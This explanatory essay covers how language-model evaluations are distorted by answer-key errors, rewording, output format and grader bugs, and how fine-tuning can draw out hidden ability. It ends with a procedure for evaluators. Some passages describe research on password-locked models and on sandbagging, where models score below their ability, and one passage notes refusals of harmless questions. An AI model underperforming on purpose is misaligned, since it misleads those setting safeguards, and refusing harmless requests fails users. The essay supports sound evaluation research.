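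Requiring an exact answer makes guessing much less of a problem, but the answer key still has to be right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines how models reason about the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. It uses only the 144 exact-match questions out of 228. Of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered those 16 correctly would be marked wrong, and a search over formats would favour any prompt that led a model to give the same wrong answers as the key. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the answer to one about metal fatigue depends on an assumed maximum number of load cycles, and the key uses ten million, although one million is just as standard.

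### Several wordings of one question

Faghih and colleagues measured both kinds of error question by question. They took factual questions and maths problems from four benchmarks and had GPT-4.1-mini reword them, for instance by reordering clauses or making the tone more formal. Automatic checks removed rewordings that were too close to the original or that changed its meaning. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions and agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The 13 models answered without random sampling, so any change in an answer should come from the rewording.

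The study's *any-paraphrase* score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording. Its *all-paraphrase* score is the share that the model answers correctly in every wording. These are results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions:

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Any wording | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
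| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 49.9% | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 72.9% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.8% | 29.6% | 51.0% | 13.1% |

Wording changes which questions a model answers correctly, but the average hardly differs from the score on the original wording because gains on some questions cancel out losses on others. The small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and when its most common answer across the wordings was counted. Yet the two methods gave different results (correct, incorrect or declined to answer) for 23% of the questions.

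Faghih and colleagues treat the any-paraphrase score as an estimate of a model's knowledge. They argue that luck is unlikely to explain the score, because the models generated their answers instead of choosing from a list. A random guess at the capital of France could be any of thousands of cities. This argument is convincing for questions about capitals but less so for TruthfulQA, where a question may have only two likely answers, the misconception and the truth. If a model's answers switch between those two across paraphrases, at least one will be right.

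Both scores also depend on how many wordings the evaluator tries, since each extra wording can only raise the first and lower the second. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, then with nine wordings it would get at least one right on practically every question but all nine right on only 39% of them. That 61-point gap would come from a fairly ordinary error rate. Any-paraphrase scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies used about the same number of wordings.

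A follow-up experiment shows how a new format can raise a score without bringing out much knowledge. Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of each question before answering it, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% of questions, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2% because it declined far less often. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 19% right before and 15% after. Its gain seems to have come from attempting more questions and happening to get some of them right. GPT-4.1's improvement was more convincing, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no change in wrong ones.

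### When the format is not to blame

A drop in score after a change of format doesn't necessarily come from the format itself. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) tested models that had to answer in JSON, a notation with labelled fields that programs can read easily. On 100 hard competition maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with free step-by-step reasoning and 88.7% in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%.

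The JSON instructions were also much longer than the ordinary prompt and asked for more, including a restatement of the problem and a check of each step. Fan added a control prompt that asked for the same things in ordinary prose. Haiku scored 80.7% with it, so about 8 of the 36 points came from the longer instructions and the other 28 from having to write JSON.

Much of Haiku's 28-point loss with JSON came from answers that hit the output limit and stopped before the end, so the loss doesn't show that JSON made Haiku reason badly. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 62.3% to 34.3%, and a limit four times as high eliminated its cut-offs but not the loss. An evaluator who looked only at each model's two scores would have explained both losses the same way, although a higher limit might have recovered most of Haiku's.

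When the models reasoned freely first and then converted the result into JSON, they recovered most of the loss. Haiku reached 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once. GPT-4o similarly improved at chess when it copied out the game record before moving, and in both cases the model did the hard part in a familiar kind of text.

Fan concludes that a demanding format hurts a model only when the task already takes up most of its capacity. This is reasonable and fits the results for easy problems, where JSON changed every model's score by no more than four points. But Haiku and Sonnet were almost equally good at the hard problems without JSON, and with it one lost 36 points while the other lost none. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how much capacity a model has to spare, and unless there is some other way to measure it, the explanation can only be applied once the results are known.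 Whether or not the explanation is right, a format that seems harmless on easy questions still needs testing on questions close to the model's limit.

In the other cautionary case, the wrong format made a model seem to have lost an ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they checked did worse on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points, which looked as if learning one skill had made the models forget another. When they asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only the letter of the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points. That gain is about five questions, so it is better evidence that the deficit was not real than that the models had improved.

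Letter-only answers are not the better test for every kind of question. On logic questions, this format cut the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% it would get by guessing. Those questions take several steps, and a model that may write only one letter cannot write out the steps. Kirouane and Petrocheilos recommend choosing the format separately for each kind of question.

Their study also describes several faults in the software that ran the tests and read the answers, each of which could pass for a difference in ability:

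- The prompt asked for a final line with the answer, but the scoring program searched the whole response and took the last option it mentioned. If a model answered B and then explained why D was wrong, the program recorded D. On one set of questions, this created a false difference of 29.8 points in favour of the fine-tuned model.
- The program read numbers in the English way. Greek writes seventeen thousand five hundred as 17.500, which the program took for seventeen and a half.
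- A default setting switched off reasoning without any warning, and for four hours the researchers generated results for the wrong condition. They noticed only because they were repeating a measurement whose result they already knew.

Many of the fine-tuned models' answers also lacked the requested final line. One early version left it out on 70% of the Greek questions. That version scored 74.6% on maths overall, but 92.2% on the maths answers that included the line. The second figure may be too high, since a model probably includes the line more often on questions it finds easy. Even so, the gap is large enough that an evaluator should report how many answers the program couldn't read in the normal way.

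### Fine-tuning as a test

If no prompt works, an evaluator can train the model on some correct answers and test it again. With an ordinary model, it is hard to tell how well this brings out hidden capabilities, because nobody knows the model's full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem with *password-locked models*, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers can measure that ability using the password, then fine-tune the model on prompts without it and see how much of the ability they recover.

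Greenblatt and colleagues tested models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks. Three needed long answers: writing programs, solving maths problems and explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. For these, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were not much better than four. The fourth was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, which took a few hundred examples. They suggest this is because a single letter contains much less information than a whole program and is easier to memorise.

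The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below their full ability, no matter how many answers were used. The researchers point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, in which it fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. The same problem will affect any evaluation of skills in which a model might surpass the people who write the examples.

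An evaluator who can recognise good answers but can't write them can train the model with reinforcement learning. This training recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did poorly in maths when the model started out so weak that it almost never produced a right answer to reward.

The source of the examples also matters. In maths, training on answers to one type of problem unlocked the other types as well as training on a mixture did. But training on a subject that wasn't locked did little to unlock those that were. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a larger model in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Training on one correct worked answer from the evaluation restored full performance in every model that had been scoring below its ability, whereas training on other evaluation tasks did not.

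### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Quick success after fine-tuning suggests that a model already had most of the skill, because a few examples contain very little information. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, so 16 such answers carry at most 32 bits, about as much as four characters of ordinary text. The questions contain information too, but it's hard to see how 16 of them could teach a model to play chess. They could well teach it that the person asking wants a letter as the answer, or wants the true answer rather than a popular one.

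However, numbers of examples are not comparable between tasks, because one worked programming answer may contain more text than several hundred multiple-choice answers. Giving the same examples to a comparison model that lacks the skill is more informative. If the comparison model needs 50,000 chess questions to reach a level that the tested model reaches after 50, nearly all of the tested model's skill must have come from its earlier training.

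Training on wrong answers is another useful control. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers no better than the ones they already gave, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though those answers can hardly have taught the skill. Similarly, Jang and colleagues found that practice with false capitals helped a model retrieve true ones. If scores rise as much with wrong answers as with right ones, an evaluator can conclude that the content of the examples didn't cause the improvement.

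A rise in score after training is good evidence that a model can do better than its first score, but it doesn't reliably show why that score was low. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, one team of researchers had to work out which of five models were scoring below their ability. The team classified one model correctly using prompts, transcripts and probes, and two once it could also fine-tune the models. Training restored the affected models, but it sometimes improved the normal ones as well. The reason for a low score may not matter to someone who only needs to know what the model can do.

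A rise can also be due to chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one model three times with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They calculate that, given this variation, reliably detecting a real difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 training runs of each kind. Their training runs were much longer than a test with a few examples, whose results may vary less or more. Either way, a gap of a few points between two single runs is weak evidence of a real difference.

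If the score doesn't rise after fine-tuning, that doesn't prove the model lacks the ability either. GPT-3.5 still made more illegal chess moves in the move-by-move layout after fine-tuning than it did with the whole record in one message. Greenblatt and colleagues, like Taylor and colleagues, also warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock, because someone deliberately put the good behaviour behind a simple switch. An ability that ordinary training has left hard to reach may not have such a switch. In a small artificial task, locks that went deeper into the model took two to four times as many examples to undo, though still not many.

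This matters to developers and public bodies because the results of tests for dangerous abilities help decide which safeguards a model gets. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to include fine-tuning in such tests. Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, go further and advise developers to train on examples from the evaluation itself. This is hard to reconcile with keeping test questions secret from models, so an evaluator who follows the advice needs separate questions for training and scoring.

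### Ceilings and floors

A model's ceiling is the best score anyone can get out of it, and its floor is how much it gets right every time, however users phrase the request. The floor matters more to people who rely on the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both on 544 simple questions, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, layouts or details but the same task.

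Each model attempted every question six times. If c of the n attempts at a question are correct, then for k attempts drawn at random,

P(at least one correct) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

P(all correct) = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With n = 6 and k = 4, a model that gets five of its six attempts right has a perfect ceiling on that question, but its floor is only 5/15, or one third. For a whole family, the ceiling is the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right, four at each question. The floor is the chance that all 16 are.

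| Model | Single attempts correct | Ceiling | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

These models have nearly the same ceiling, although the last of them fails nearly a third of its single attempts. Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail elementary tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of ability. That may be true, but the ceiling is weak evidence for it, because a model gets credit for a family if it answers any one of the four variants correctly once, and the four may not be equally hard. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, in 78 of 108 attempts, while the other three variants together produced 11 failures. The simplest explanation is that this variant is harder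 than the others, even though people had checked that the task was the same.

GPT-6.2 Astra's results are the most relevant to format gaps. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four attempts and 97.5% correctly all four times. Its results on a given question therefore rarely vary between attempts, and asking again doesn't help with the roughly 2% it gets wrong. Asking a variant of the question usually does help. Among the top 12 models, only one question failed in between 61% and 85% of the question families with any failure. In weaker models, much more of the failure is random. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 83.6% of questions right at least once in four attempts but only 52.6% all four times.

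These floors don't apply to everyday requests, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one of several models failed while it was being written. There is also no human floor to compare them with. People answered only the first question of each family, once and without a calculator, and got 90.8% right. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance on each question would answer all four in a family correctly 68% of the time, even with one attempt at each. The best models might therefore be more consistent than people on this test, though nobody has measured this.

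A setting can change the floor a lot without changing the ceiling. When GPT-6.2 Astra reasoned at low effort, its floor fell from 92.4% to 74.3%, while its ceiling stayed at 100%. An evaluator testing only for dangerous abilities would have missed this drop because the ceiling didn't change, but a developer with a product built on the model would have noticed it.

Refusals count differently for the two purposes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts at these harmless questions, which lowered its floor by 4.4 points. Each refusal is a failure for a user who needed an answer. In a test for dangerous abilities, a refusal shows that the model won't help with that prompt, but someone may still be able to draw out the ability with another wording.

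A model's ceiling can overstate how dangerous it is. A person who can make a hundred attempts benefits fully from the best one only if they can recognise it. This is easy with chess moves, because an engine can pick out the good ones. If wrong answers look as plausible as right ones, a model that is right once in 16 attempts is much less useful to someone trying to misuse it than its ceiling suggests. Plans with many steps also depend on reliability. If each of 20 steps has a 90% chance of success and there is no way to notice and correct errors, the whole plan succeeds only about 12% of the time.

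### A procedure for an evaluator

1. Decide whether the ceiling or the floor matters. For a ceiling, write down who might want the ability and which tools, reference works and access to fine-tuning they would have.
2. Write questions that a program can check, if possible without a short list of options. Check a sample of the answer key by hand. Divide the questions into one set for choosing formats, one for training and one for the final score.
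3. Try formats that really differ from one another. For chess, these would include a bare game record, a FEN line, a direct question about a square, and an instruction to write out the board before answering. Run each with reasoning on and off, and set a high output limit.
4. Read some of the raw answers before looking at any scores. Count refusals, answers that stopped at the limit and answers that the program couldn't read separately from wrong ones.
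5. Pick the best format on the first set of questions and score it on the last. Put a comparison model that lacks the skill through the same process, and give the chance level next to every score.
6. If the score is still low and the ceiling matters, fine-tune on good examples from the training set. Start with one and increase the number in steps, with several random starting points. Repeat the training with wrong answers and with the comparison model.
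7. For a floor, use the format that people will actually use. Ask each question in several wordings and several times, and report how often the model gets all of them right.
8. Publish every format tried, including the ones that failed, and the time spent looking. If nothing worked, report that the model failed under these formats and this amount of training, and leave open what a longer search might find.
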